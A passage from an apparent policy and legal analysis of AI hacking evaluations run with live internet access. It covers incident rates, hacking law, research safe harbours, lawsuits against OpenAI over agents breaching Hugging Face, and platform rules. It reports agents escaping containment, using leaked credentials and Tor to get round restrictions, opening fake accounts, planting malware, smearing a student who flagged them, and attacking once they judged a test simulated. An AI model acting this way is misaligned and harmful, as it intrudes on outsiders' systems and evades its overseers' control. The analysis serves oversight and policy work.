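Irregular argues that realistic tests sometimes need internet access because real attackers rely on it. Developers test models before release to find out what a malicious user could do with them. If a test leaves out internet access, which every attacker has, the model may look safer than it is, and the developer may release it with weaker safeguards than it needs. The resulting harm could be much larger than any harm caused by a test.

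This argument is good when using the internet is part of the skill under test, as when an agent has to research a company or find leaked passwords. It is weaker when the target is inside a simulated network. One of Irregular's scenarios tested whether a model could help a malicious employee take data from a company's database. The database had an internal address, and the vast majority of runs never left the simulation. Anthropic reports that most of its cybersecurity evaluations have no internet connection, so it evidently finds offline results useful for release decisions.

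AISI admits that it was slow to revisit the trade-off between realism and risk as models improved. The delay mattered because stronger agents can do more damage to outsiders, but they can also make more use of the internet, so offline tests underestimate them by more. AISI already used fine-grained network controls in its other evaluations, and now requires its staff to justify internet access in cyber tests as well.

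Evaluators also want to know whether an agent will hurt people when it has the chance, not just how well it can hack. Simulation has a serious drawback here because an agent may attack only after correctly stating that its environment is simulated, as Anthropic found with its newer models. A real connection does not reliably solve this. The research model in Anthropic's third incident examined its connection at length and concluded that it was on a replica of the entire internet. Testing whether an agent harms people by exposing real strangers to it would also be very hard to justify to an ethics board.

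### How many incidents to expect

An evaluator needs to know roughly how often harm occurs to weigh it against realism. Two of the 2026 cases include counts of both affected runs and total runs. Suppose each run independently has the same probability *p* of affecting an outsider. Then, on average, *np* of *n* runs affect an outsider, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

Anthropic's July review found 6 affected runs in 141,006, so the probability *p* that a run is affected is about 0.0000426. For 10,000 runs, the expected number of affected runs is 0.43, and the chance of at least one is about 35%. AISI found 10 affected runs in 122, or about one in twelve. At that rate, eight runs give about an even chance of at least one affected run, and 10,000 runs would give about 820.

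Even the lower rate matters for an evaluator that runs many simulations. Irregular typically runs at least thousands before a model's release, so a rate near its own upper figure of one in 10,000 could mean an incident every few releases.

The two rates differ by a factor of nearly 2,000, and neither describes AI agents in general. AISI's figure is an average over seven models that behaved very differently, so a different mix of models would have produced a different figure. Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol account for all ten affected runs, while the other five models had none in 44 runs combined. Those 44 runs are also weak evidence that the five models are safe, because a true incident rate of 6% or 7% would still produce the same result about one time in twenty.

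The tests also differed, as did the method of counting runs, and the rate depends heavily on which runs the evaluator includes in the total. Dividing Anthropic's final count of seven affected runs by the roughly 481 million transcripts in its later search would give a rate of about one in 69 million, compared with one in 23,500 from almost the same events. Many of those transcripts had nothing to do with hacking.

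The runs were also not independent. If the four Anthropic runs that hit the same company count as one incident, there were three incidents, and the chance of at least one incident in 10,000 runs falls from 35% to about 19%. AISI's ten affected runs may also be only a few separate failures, since some agents reused accounts left by earlier ones.

For example, suppose one scenario in a hundred has a flaw, and each run of a flawed scenario has a one-in-ten chance of affecting an outsider. On average, one run in a thousand will affect an outsider. An evaluator who runs a thousand different scenarios once each should expect one affected run, with a 63% chance of at least one. An evaluator who runs a single scenario a thousand times has the same average, but will almost certainly see either no affected runs or, with a 1% chance, about a hundred. Halving the number of runs would barely change that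 1% chance, but finding and fixing the flaw before the first run would remove it.

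## Legal cover for researchers, and liability when an AI agent breaks in

If a program under test breaks into a stranger's computer, the laboratory's legal position depends largely on what its staff intended. The main hacking laws in the United States and Britain punish people who mean to enter a computer without permission. This intent requirement helps a malware researcher whose sample leaks by accident, and it makes it hard to convict an AI developer over an intrusion that its staff didn't ask for, even if the test was careless.

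### What the hacking laws forbid

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 each contain several offences, which differ in how much the accused must have intended.

| Offence | State of mind the prosecutor must prove | What else the prosecutor must prove |
|---|---|---|
| US, obtaining information: section 1030(a)(2)(C) | Intentional access without authorisation, or beyond it | The person obtained information |
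| US, intentional damage: section 1030(a)(5)(A) | Knowingly sending a program or command, and intending damage | Damage |
| US, reckless damage: section 1030(a)(5)(B) | Intentional access without authorisation, and recklessness about damage | Damage |
| US, other damage: section 1030(a)(5)(C) | Intentional access without authorisation | Damage and loss |
| UK, unauthorised access: section 1 | Intent to get access to a program or data, and knowledge that the access is unauthorised | The person made a computer do something to that end, successfully or not |
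| UK, impairment: section 3 | Knowledge that the act is unauthorised, and intent or recklessness about impairing a computer or its data | An unauthorised act, whether or not it impairs anything |
| UK, attack tools: section 3A | Intent that someone use the tool for a hacking offence or, for a supplier, belief that someone is likely to | Making, supplying or obtaining the tool |

*Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues, 2020) explains that the US statute protects practically any computer connected to the internet, and that "damage" includes any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program or a system. An agent that deletes a stranger's records therefore causes damage. An agent that only copies them may still commit the first offence in the table, if a court finds that somebody intended the access.

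When Siva Kumar and colleagues wrote their paper, US appeal courts disagreed about people who use a valid account for a forbidden purpose. Four courts thought that breaking the terms of service could make such access a crime, and three did not. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court adopted the narrower view, as the paper had predicted. Under that ruling, users exceed authorised access if they enter parts of a system that are off limits to them, but not merely because they enter permitted parts with a bad motive. The ruling matters most to people who test a company's AI model through an ordinary account, and offers little protection when an agent gets in with stolen credentials.

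Possessing malware usually carries less legal risk than releasing it. Under the British rule on attack tools, a researcher who obtains a sample only to study it lacks the intent needed for an offence, but someone who supplies a working sample believing the recipient will probably misuse it commits one. The Council of Europe's cybercrime convention, which binds both Britain and the United States, expressly exempts authorised testing from its rule on such tools. The US restrictions that Burstein describes are narrower. They cover trafficking in passwords with intent to defraud, and distributing software whose primary purpose is to get past the technical locks on copyrighted works.

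Running a sample with a live connection is riskier. Burstein thinks it is probably legal for researchers to let their own machines become infected, because this gives them no access to anyone else's. But letting an infected machine obey an order to flood a website looks like taking part in the attack. A malware operator may also store illegal files on the machine. US law makes it a crime to knowingly possess images of child abuse, with only a narrow defence for people who find a few, report them and destroy them.

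Burstein's reassurance about accidental leaks is based on the offence of intentional damage. The other two damage offences do not require intent to damage, but they do require intentional access, which is also missing when malware escapes through a faulty firewall. A researcher who connects a self-spreading worm to the open internet, knowing that it will infect other people's machines, is in a much worse position, because a jury may infer that someone who was practically certain of a result intended it.

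### What the research safe harbours cover

A safe harbour is a rule or promise that shields someone from prosecution or suit if they meet stated conditions. In May 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Its policy sets three conditions:

1. The researcher accesses a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw in good faith.
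2. The researcher works in a way designed to avoid any harm to individuals or the public.
3. The researcher uses the results mainly to improve the security or safety of that class of devices or services, or of their users.

A live-malware experiment fits the first condition poorly, because a researcher whose worm escapes into a hospital's computer was studying the worm, not the hospital's security flaws. The second condition is easier to meet, because a laboratory can design its work to avoid harm and still have an accident. However, the two teams in Rossow and colleagues' survey that deliberately used no containment would struggle to meet it. The third should be easy to meet, since knowing how a worm works helps to protect the machines it infects.

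An evaluation of an AI agent fits the policy even less well, because its purpose is to measure the agent's abilities. Even a researcher who meets all three conditions gets only a statement of how federal prosecutors will use their discretion. The policy gives defendants no enforceable rights and does not bind state prosecutors, foreign prosecutors or the company whose computer the program entered.

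The copyright exemption is narrower. US law forbids people to break the digital locks on copyrighted software, but the Librarian of Congress grants exemptions for three years at a time. The security research exemption, renewed in October 2024, applies if the researcher acquired the device lawfully or has permission from the system's owner or operator. The work must be done in good faith and in an environment designed to avoid harm. The exemption helps researchers who want to take apart the software in a car or a medical device. It offers almost no protection after a leak, because the victim's complaint is about the intrusion, not copyright, and the exemption expressly provides no defence under the hacking statute.

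Belgium put stronger protection into a statute in 2023 and restated it in its cybersecurity law of 2024. A researcher there may probe a system without the owner's consent, on these conditions:

- They have no fraudulent or harmful intent.
- They do only what is necessary and proportionate to confirm a vulnerability and report it.
- They notify the owner and the national cybersecurity centre within 24 hours of finding it, and send a full report within 72 hours.
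- They publish nothing about it without the centre's agreement.

A malware laboratory could easily meet the first condition. It would probably fail the second, because infecting a stranger's computer is rarely a proportionate way to confirm a flaw. It might also fail the third, since it may not know whose machine the program reached.

Portugal amended its cybercrime law in December 2025, and its rules are less open to interpretation. The law protects people who look for vulnerabilities they did not create, seek no gain beyond their normal pay, report what they find at once and, within ten days of the repair, delete the data they obtained. It rules out installing malware, phishing, stealing passwords and tricking people, so several things agents did in 2026 would have disqualified a human researcher from protection.

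For years, campaigners in Britain have asked for a statutory defence to the Computer Misuse Act 1990. Dan Jarvis, the security minister, said in December 2025 that the government was considering one for researchers who find and report vulnerabilities within certain safeguards. The law firm Mishcon de Reya described no such defence when it analysed the Act in July 2026. Unless Parliament enacts one, a British researcher who probes a system without consent depends on prosecutors' discretion. The defence Jarvis described would probably not help a laboratory whose malware escaped, because it concerns finding and reporting vulnerabilities.

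The safe harbours in Belgian and Portuguese law are written for researchers who choose which computer to examine, but in a live run the program may select the target. They therefore give malware laboratories little protection. The laboratories rely instead on containment and, if that fails, on being able to show that they did not intend the intrusion.

### The Morris worm

The first famous prosecution under the US statute concerned an experiment. On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, or self-copying program, onto the internet from a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to show how weak the network's security was. The worm got into other machines by exploiting flaws in two common programs, by using settings that let some computers accept logins from others without a password, and by guessing passwords.

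Morris did not want the worm to slow computers down, so he had it check whether each machine already had a copy. Administrators could have blocked it by making their machines always report a copy, so he had the worm install itself anyway every seventh time a machine reported one. He badly underestimated how often the worm would check. Copies piled up and machines crashed at universities, military sites and research centres. He and a friend sent out anonymous instructions for killing the worm, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late to help. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident*, the worm infected a tenth of the machines then on the internet.

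A jury convicted Morris, and the judge sentenced him to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. On appeal he argued that the government should have had to prove he intended to cause damage, not just to get into the computers. A federal appeal court rejected this in 1991. It read "intentionally" in the statute as applying only to the access, partly because an earlier provision had repeated the mental element for what followed the access and this one did not. Congress later split the offence into the three kinds of damage in the table above. The last requires intentional access but no particular state of mind about the damage, which is close to how the court understood the original offence.

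In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) asks why prosecutors are not charging OpenAI under the statute used in the Morris worm case, and how the two cases differ. He describes the worm as another experiment that escaped the lab.

Morris deliberately released his worm and wrote it to enter other people's computers, but he failed to control how fast it spread. OpenAI, by contrast, wanted its agents to attack a set of exercises and tried, inadequately, to keep the agents offline. The Morris ruling relieves prosecutors of proving that a defendant intended the damage, but the missing element in OpenAI's case is intent to *access* Hugging Face. One of Schneier's readers similarly replied that the 2026 case looked more like recklessness and that the statute was not meant for this.

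The court held Morris responsible for where his program went, even though he did not steer it from machine to machine. His wish to expose bad security did not excuse him. Both points would count against an evaluator who deliberately released an agent onto outsiders' systems and later defended it as research, or against a malware researcher who knowingly let a worm spread.

### Whose intent counts when an agent breaks in

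Many of the agents' actions would look criminal if a person had taken them. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) lists using compromised credentials, exploiting vulnerabilities and retrieving information from production systems. But a prosecutor has to charge a person or a company, and then prove the defendant's state of mind.

*Autonomous Hacking* (2026), an advisory from the US law firm Alston & Bird, distinguishes three situations. If a user tells an agent to break into a company, the user's intent is plain and the agent is a tool. If a user gives a capable agent a vague goal, the case depends on whether the break-in was foreseeable enough for a court to treat the user as knowingly taking part. If the agent does something that neither its developer nor its operator expected, criminal intent is very hard to prove.

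The 2026 tests lie somewhere between the last two. The evaluators told the agents to hack, but intended different targets. They knew the agents were good at hacking, and in most cases they had switched off safeguards that might have stopped them. Alston & Bird accept that disabled controls, ignored warnings or earlier incidents could change the analysis even if the agent acted unexpectedly.

Earlier incidents are the main difficulty for OpenAI. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) summarises a chronology from LASST, the legal nonprofit that sued the company in September. According to LASST, agents had been getting online through the software-package service since May and took administrator control of it on 26 June. OpenAI took the service offline on 5 July and resumed its evaluations on 7 July, days before the attack on Hugging Face. The agents quickly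 built a new message board. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports LASST's allegation that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control.

If true, that allegation makes the attack look foreseeable, but it doesn't show that OpenAI knew its agents were entering Hugging Face. US courts let prosecutors prove knowledge through *wilful blindness*, but the Supreme Court held in 2011 that the defendant must believe a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Failing to check the logs carefully enough is negligence or, at worst, recklessness.

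Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, are more confident that the statute applies. They point to the offence of reckless damage and argue that a developer may have recklessly disregarded a known risk if it disabled safeguards on a model built to exploit software and left the model any route to the internet. They also cite *Bowen v. Porsche*, a 2021 civil case in which the court found that car owners had adequately alleged intent because Porsche had accessed their vehicles with a remote software update, even though the resulting damage was unintended.

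This argument treats the first half of the offence too briefly. Recklessness in that clause applies to the damage, and the prosecutor must still prove that the defendant intentionally accessed the computer. Porsche intentionally sent its update to the cars and Morris intentionally released his worm, but OpenAI did not send its agents to Hugging Face.

A prosecutor could try to attribute the agent's intent to the company. US companies can be criminally liable for what employees do in the course of their work and at least partly for the company's benefit. If the same rule applied to AI agents, an agent's written plan to break in could be used as evidence against its developer. METR has found agents that recognised their activity as out of scope. But an agent is not an employee, and Cohen and colleagues note that no court has yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system caused the intrusion.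 President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 directs the Attorney General to prioritise hacking cases that involve AI but, as Alston & Bird point out, does not widen the offences.

British law has a similar gap. Mishcon de Reya note that the offence of unauthorised access requires an intention to secure that access, which OpenAI apparently lacked. They ask whether Parliament should make it a crime to release a dangerous system negligently or recklessly. They do not discuss the separate offence of impairment, for which recklessness can be enough. That offence would not cover an evaluator who believes the agent is attacking a simulation, because the accused must also know that the act is unauthorised.

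A new offence of reckless release would have to define "dangerous system", and a broad definition would include malware samples and ordinary tools for testing security. That might be reasonable, because a laboratory that runs a live worm with no containment is reckless in much the same way as a developer who runs a capable agent without checking its network connection. The hard part would be deciding how much containment is enough to avoid the charge.

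Mishcon de Reya also warn that the next organisation will find it harder to say it could not have foreseen such an intrusion. That already applied to AISI, whose tests went wrong a few days after OpenAI announced on 21 July that agents in a hacking test had attacked a real company, Hugging Face.

Cohen and colleagues advise developers to record each decision to reduce safeguards, including the risks they considered, the containment they relied on and who approved it. They think the record can be an effective defence against a charge of recklessness. But if a developer writes in a memo that the agent may get online through a weak firewall, then runs the test without fixing it, the memo would be strong evidence of recklessness.

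### Civil claims

An injured company can sue without waiting for a prosecutor. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation seek compensation or a court order, if the loss passes a threshold, usually $5,000. Alston & Bird lists investigation and repair costs among the losses a company may seek to recover, so a victim could have a claim even if the agent destroyed nothing. But the claimant still has to prove a violation, which raises the same problem of intent.

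The closest civil precedent so far, *Amazon v. Perplexity*, concerns Perplexity's AI browser, which shopped on Amazon through customers' accounts. The customers had agreed to this, but Amazon had told Perplexity to stop. A court found that Amazon was likely to succeed on some of its claims and granted a preliminary injunction, which is on hold during an appeal. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the court applied ordinary computer access law to the agent and did not ask whether a human had directed each visit.

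That reasoning would help a victim whose complaints a developer had ignored, but it helps less with a first intrusion that the developer did not know about. Perplexity wanted its browser to use Amazon, whereas Anthropic did not know that its agents could reach any real company.

A negligence claim does not require proof of intent. The claimant must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a kind of harm the law compensates. When Burstein considered laboratories that run live malware, in about 2008, nobody had sued one, perhaps because there had been no accidents. He doubted that a claimant could prove a breach, because their designers took care to leave few connections to the internet. He also thought it an open question whether a laboratory owed other internet users a duty of care.

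The mistaken access in Irregular's environment and AISI's outdated decision to allow open access seem to make breach easier to prove, but the duty itself remains uncertain. US courts are also often reluctant to compensate purely financial loss in negligence cases, and most of the losses the agents caused were of that kind: staff time, exposed credentials and systems to rebuild.

Under strict liability, the claimant would not have to prove carelessness. Burstein thought it unlikely to apply to escaped malware, because it covers activities that are uncommon and that remain dangerous even when people take due care, such as blasting with dynamite in a city. Internet users encounter malicious traffic all the time, so another worm would not be unusual. Hundreds of cooperating agents with their safeguards off are much less common. But if a properly isolated network would have stopped them, due care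 can prevent the harm, and the claim is really one of negligence. A developer who argues that no reasonable precaution would have contained its agents strengthens the case for strict liability.

Since 1 January 2026, section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from using the defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". A claimant must still prove every element of the claim, including knowledge where the claim requires it.

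### The lawsuits since July 2026

The court actions that followed the Hugging Face attack were civil, and Hugging Face did not bring them. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September. It alleges that OpenAI broke California's hacking law by knowingly and without permission accessing Hugging Face's systems or causing someone to access them. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) quotes LASST's central claim that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents".

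LASST sued OpenAI under California's Unfair Competition Law, which requires it to show an injury of its own. It says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators, campaigners and the public about the attack. In 2023 the California Supreme Court accepted diverted staff time as an injury in a case brought by a doctors' association, which makes LASST's claim more plausible. The suit asks the court to forbid OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without authorisation, either itself or through its agents. It does not seek damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

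The ban on blaming autonomous AI helps LASST's case but may not be enough to win it. The hacking law applies to someone who acts *knowingly*, so LASST has to show what OpenAI knew. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, says the group brought the case because Hugging Face, the obvious claimant, was not acting.

California opened a formal investigation of OpenAI in August. The California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) records that the office served the company with a subpoena in late September. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued on 16 November. Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) cites a BBC report that this appears to be the first such suit by a US state over the incident.

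*California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes two main claims: that OpenAI created a public nuisance by testing advanced models without the necessary safeguards and monitoring, and that it broke the Unfair Competition Law by misleading users and the public about its testing. Burstein quotes a definition of public nuisance as an unreasonable interference with a right common to the general public, and mentions it as a hypothetical claim against malware laboratories. A nuisance claim suits the 2026 case because the state can argue about how OpenAI ran its tests without proving that anyone there intended to enter Hugging Face.

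The state's case relies heavily on repeated incidents. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. The complaint names incidents at RubyGems, the Wikimedia Foundation and a German site called DseWiki, and alleges that OpenAI has warned dozens of other organisations that its agents entered their systems. Some agents reached employee records with names, birth dates and addresses. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable". These are allegations, but OpenAI will find the figure of 80 awkward to dispute if it supplied that figure itself.

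OpenAI answers that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) also lists what OpenAI says it has done since, including technical and independent reports and stronger safeguards. The incidents at Anthropic and Google give the reply some force, but it has a weakness as a legal defence, because a danger that the whole industry has identified is also foreseeable.

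California is seeking a court order that would change how OpenAI works, the surrender of profits from the practices the state complains of, and penalties of $2,500 per violation. The penalties would total $200,000, a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size, if the court counted each of 80 incidents as a violation, but $2.5 billion if it counted each of a million misled users. The order may matter more than the penalties, since it could set rules for how OpenAI runs its tests.

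Florida has asked for something closer to advance control. Bot Mutiny reports that on 28 September the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sought a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight. The request was part of a suit that Florida had brought in June, before the Hugging Face attack.

### Safe harbours for people who test AI models

AI researchers have also proposed safe harbours for outsiders who test a company's model by trying to make it misbehave. These testers may break the terms of service, lose their accounts or face legal threats. Siva Kumar and colleagues examined the hacking statute and thought that tricking a model into a wrong answer was unlikely to be an offence, because the tester breaks through no barrier and damages nothing. They considered copying a model by asking it many questions riskier in the courts that then treated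 a breach of terms as unauthorised access.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, a 2024 paper by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposes two protections for people who test a company's AI models in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing flaws. (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) The company would promise not to sue them, which the paper calls a legal safe harbour, and not to suspend their accounts for the testing, which it calls a technical safe harbour. To prevent companies from shutting out their critics, the paper suggests letting independent bodies such as universities choose which researchers get this access, or setting up a fair appeals process.

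The US Copyright Office considered a related request in the same year, for an exemption that would let researchers bypass the technical protections on generative AI models to study bias and other harmful outputs. It advised against the exemption because it thought the researchers' difficulties came mainly from the platforms' control over accounts rather than from copyright law, so an exemption would not have solved them.

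In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs bug-reporting programmes for other organisations, published an industry version, the *Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor*. An organisation that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, not to take legal action over it, and to waive terms of service that would interfere with it. The commitment covers only AI systems the organisation owns or controls.

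These proposals can protect testers only from the company whose model they test, because a developer can waive only its own claims. They do nothing for people whom the model might harm during the test. AISI didn't need such a waiver in July 2026, because Anthropic and OpenAI had given it their models to test. The open-source maintainer whom its agent pressured had not waived his rights, and neither developer could have waived them for him.

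## Consent from network owners, internet providers and platforms

The companies that carry a laboratory's internet traffic can cut it off under their own contracts, even if it is never prosecuted. They don't have to prove intent or harm. The laboratory therefore has to stay on good terms with its provider, and it needs explicit consent from the owner of any system it means to attack.

### How providers police their customers

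Internet providers and hosting companies use acceptable-use policies to set out what customers may do. The policy of AWS (2021), Amazon's cloud computing business, forbids customers from using its services to violate the security, integrity or availability of any network, computer or user. It has no exception for research. If AWS suspects a violation, it may investigate and disable whatever it thinks is responsible.

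Enforcement often starts with a complaint. Each block of internet addresses has a registered holder, usually with a published contact for reporting abuse, so someone who sees a break-in attempt in their server logs can find out where to report it. AWS's *Abuse notice FAQs* list intrusion attempts, spam and phishing as abuse. AWS passes the complaint to the customer and may block the customer's machines or suspend the account if it gets no reply within 24 hours. The reply has to explain what the customer has done to stop the activity from recurring, which is difficult for a malware laboratory that plans to run the same sample again.

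Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, also tells customers to answer complaints within 24 hours. If a customer has no monitored contact address, Cloudflare sends the complaint to the customer's hosting provider. A complaint about a weekend test may therefore reach a company that has never heard of the laboratory.

Blocklists can cut a laboratory off even if its provider does nothing. Mail servers and firewalls refuse traffic from the suspect addresses on these lists, as Kreibich and colleagues discovered after a single kind of test email. Some lists also cover neighbouring addresses, so a laboratory's bot can stop another customer's email from arriving, which gives the provider a commercial reason to drop the laboratory.

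### How laboratories and scanning projects stay connected

Researchers who scan the whole internet have a lot of practice at not getting disconnected. They send a short message to every public address to find out, for example, how many servers have a known flaw. The message looks like the first step of an attack to the people who run those servers.

The University of Michigan team that released the scanning tool ZMap in 2013 published advice on scanning politely. The team recommended that researchers warn their local network administrators, scan no more often than the work requires, spread the traffic out so that it doesn't overwhelm anyone, and label the addresses they scan from. A worried administrator can then use a web page on the scanning machine, and the name registered for its address, to find out who is scanning, why, and how to opt out.

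Advance notice helps because staff at the provider's abuse desk, who handle complaints, then know whom to call before they disconnect anything. It doesn't oblige them to keep the connection open.

Malware laboratories can copy only some of this. Rate limits are useful, and so are dedicated addresses, because complaints lead back to the laboratory and a blocklist entry is less likely to hurt anyone else. But if an address is publicly labelled as belonging to researchers, botnet operators can read the label too and may refuse to send orders there. A laboratory can offer an opt-out list if its gateway blocks every address on the list, but hardly anyone would think to opt out of attacks by a laboratory they have never heard of.

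Labelled addresses identify the tester only if the agent can't reach the internet another way. In July 2026, an agent that AISI was testing used Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from, to get around some restrictions on GitHub. Anyone who looked up the traffic's address would have found a Tor relay rather than a British government institute.

There is little public evidence that internet providers exempt malware laboratories from their rules, though people often assume they do. Most of the arrangements on public record are informal, such as cooperation with campus network operators, or a provider that knows about the work and doesn't object. Some providers may have signed private agreements with laboratories. The few written permissions that are easy to find are narrow and come mainly from cloud companies and software platforms.

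### What cloud companies allow

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system to find its weaknesses. According to an older post on the AWS news blog, such tests normally violated the company's acceptable-use policy because they are often indistinguishable from real attacks. AWS introduced an approval procedure so that it wouldn't treat a customer's test as an attack on the customer's machines.

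AWS now lets customers run penetration tests on their own accounts without asking, but they must request permission for malware testing, simulated phishing and capture-the-flag exercises. AWS was probably thinking of contests between people when it listed capture-the-flag exercises, but it makes no exception for AI agents, so an evaluator should ask before running such an exercise on AWS.

The request has to describe the planned test, its risks and its desired outcome. In a 2022 version of *Penetration Testing*, AWS also asked for dates, the accounts and machines involved, and a telephone number. It promised that a person would acknowledge the request within two business days. Approval lasted until the end of the period the customer named, and the customer was responsible for any damage to AWS or its other customers.

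For malware analysis, AWS also requires that no malicious traffic leave the customer's private network. Its security staff recommend using a separate account and machines with no public addresses or internet access. They also advise destroying each machine after one session and turning off domain name lookups so that a sample can't look up its command server.

The one exception is that AWS can let traffic out in approved cases if customers bring their own internet addresses. AWS gives no reason for this condition, but it means any blocklist entries cover the customer's addresses instead of ones that AWS may later assign to somebody else. Of the cloud rules described here, this comes closest to a formal exemption for live malware.

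Microsoft stopped requiring its approval for penetration tests on Azure, its cloud service, in June 2017. A consultant who tests a customer's system needs explicit written authorisation from the customer, and Microsoft won't grant it on the customer's behalf. Testers may not use anyone else's credentials, even if they have leaked publicly. An evaluator working from Azure would have broken this rule when GPT-5.6 Sol picked up the access token that another agent had left in public view. Microsoft also reserves the right to interrupt a test that follows all the rules.

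The rules can be confusing as well as narrow. The Chinese documentation for Azure says that customers don't need advance approval, then in the next paragraph tells them to apply for approval at least seven days ahead.

### A live test with the owner's consent

An owner who agrees to a test can allow far more than a cloud company can. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had AI agents and ten security professionals attack a large research university's computer science networks, which contained about 8,000 machines and were in ordinary use. The team tested six existing agents and two versions of its own agent, ARTEMIS, in which one model directs others and a separate component checks each finding before submitting it.

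The scope document listed 12 address ranges, seven open to the public internet and five reachable only through the university's private connection. It also referred to the university's policy on reporting vulnerabilities, which gave testers a safe harbour and banned destructive actions. The team treated every system not on the list as out of scope, including the rest of the university, outside suppliers and cloud companies. AISI's prompt, by contrast, did not specify whether the open internet was in scope.

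The human testers could restart a machine if an attack required it, but they had to ask first if an action seemed more likely to do harm than good. Account lockouts, phishing and anything that might interrupt a service counted as unsafe.

A member of the research team watched every agent session live, while a member of the university's IT staff watched the network. The IT department had trained the watchers, who were computer science students with security experience. They could stop an agent by killing its process, shutting down its machine or cutting the machine's connection.

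The better version of ARTEMIS submitted 11 vulnerabilities, nine of them valid, and came second, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. The other version, which ran on GPT-5, also submitted 11, but only 55% were valid, and it came seventh. It cost about $18 an hour to run, compared with $59 for the better one. The rankings depend on a scoring formula that the team devised to reward difficult attacks as well as serious flaws. The university fixed all the flaws found before the team published.

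Lin and colleagues saw no agent leave the scope or do anything unsafe. That is encouraging but weak evidence, because the main comparison had only eight agent runs. Two agents refused the task and a third stalled early. Even at AISI's rate, eight runs would pass without incident about half the time. The models were also older than the ones that caused problems in 2026.

Consent also made the test less realistic. The IT staff knew about it and manually approved suspicious actions that the university's defences would normally have blocked. A real attacker wouldn't get this help, which matters for evaluators who want live access because real attackers have it.

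The university also agreed on behalf of other people. One of the professionals found a page that could list all the department's students and staff, including their home addresses. Those people had not individually agreed to the test, but they belonged to the university, the university had rules to protect them, and they benefited when it fixed the flaw. This is a fairly good example of the consent by proxy that *The Menlo Report* allows.

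### Platforms that had agreed to nothing

GitHub and PyPI had no such arrangement with the evaluators whose agents used them in 2026, only their standard terms, which already prohibited much of what the agents did.

| Matter | GitHub | PyPI |
|---|---|---|
| Opening an account | Only a human may do it, though a person may set up an account for a machine and answer for its actions | Only a human may do it; the terms leave room only for some older machine accounts |
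| Fake accounts | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Malware published for research | Allowed, unless it directly supports an unlawful attack | Prohibited, even for bug bounties |
| Attempts to break into other systems | Prohibited, except under a bug bounty programme and only against the organisation that runs it | Prohibited |

(A bug bounty is a reward that an organisation pays to people who report flaws in its systems.)

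GitHub supports publishing attack code for study because it has educational value. But it treats npm, its registry of JavaScript packages, as a place for installing and running code and "not for research", and PyPI treats its own registry the same way. The rules differ because a package in a registry can run on a stranger's computer soon after it is uploaded, often without anyone reading it. So an evaluator may publish a clearly labelled exploit on GitHub but not on PyPI.

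Mythos 5 breached PyPI's terms at the time (PyPI, 2025) by opening an account, before it uploaded anything. PyPI can end a user's access without notice, but it often learns about malware only after publication. PyPI (2026) describes an attack on LiteLLM, a package that users install roughly 1,700 times a minute. The malicious version was online for 1 hour 19 minutes before anyone reported it, and PyPI quarantined it 1 hour 12 minutes later. PyPI now has trusted reporters whose warnings can trigger quarantine automatically. This limits the damage from an agent's package, but some users may install it before it is quarantined.

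GitHub confirmed to AISI that AISI's agents had broken the platform's terms. AISI has not said which terms, but the false identities alone would breach the ban on fake accounts. The agent can't be sued for breach of contract, so it matters who the user was. GitHub's terms define a user to include an organisation that "directs the use of the Account". That describes an evaluator reasonably well, although AISI did not tell its agent to open any accounts.

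The law firm Lowenstein Sandler thinks breach of platform terms may be the most immediate legal problem in a case like this. It also points out that the people the agent targeted were not party to any contract. GitHub suspended the agent's account, but the maintainer had no agreement with AISI to enforce.

SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) identifies the person who challenged the agent's code as Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas who had no part in the government evaluation. He warned the maintainer of the myNetwork project that the agent's contribution would install malware. The agent then used a second account to try to discredit him.

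### Test copies and marked accounts

Evaluators could avoid the need for much of this consent by running their own copies of the platforms. The software behind PyPI is open source, and PyPI's terms acknowledge that other people run compatible servers. GitHub sells GitHub Enterprise Server, a version that customers can run themselves. GitHub's *Rules of Engagement* for bug bounties set no limits on research into overloading a tester's own copy, and recommend testing there rather than on the public site.

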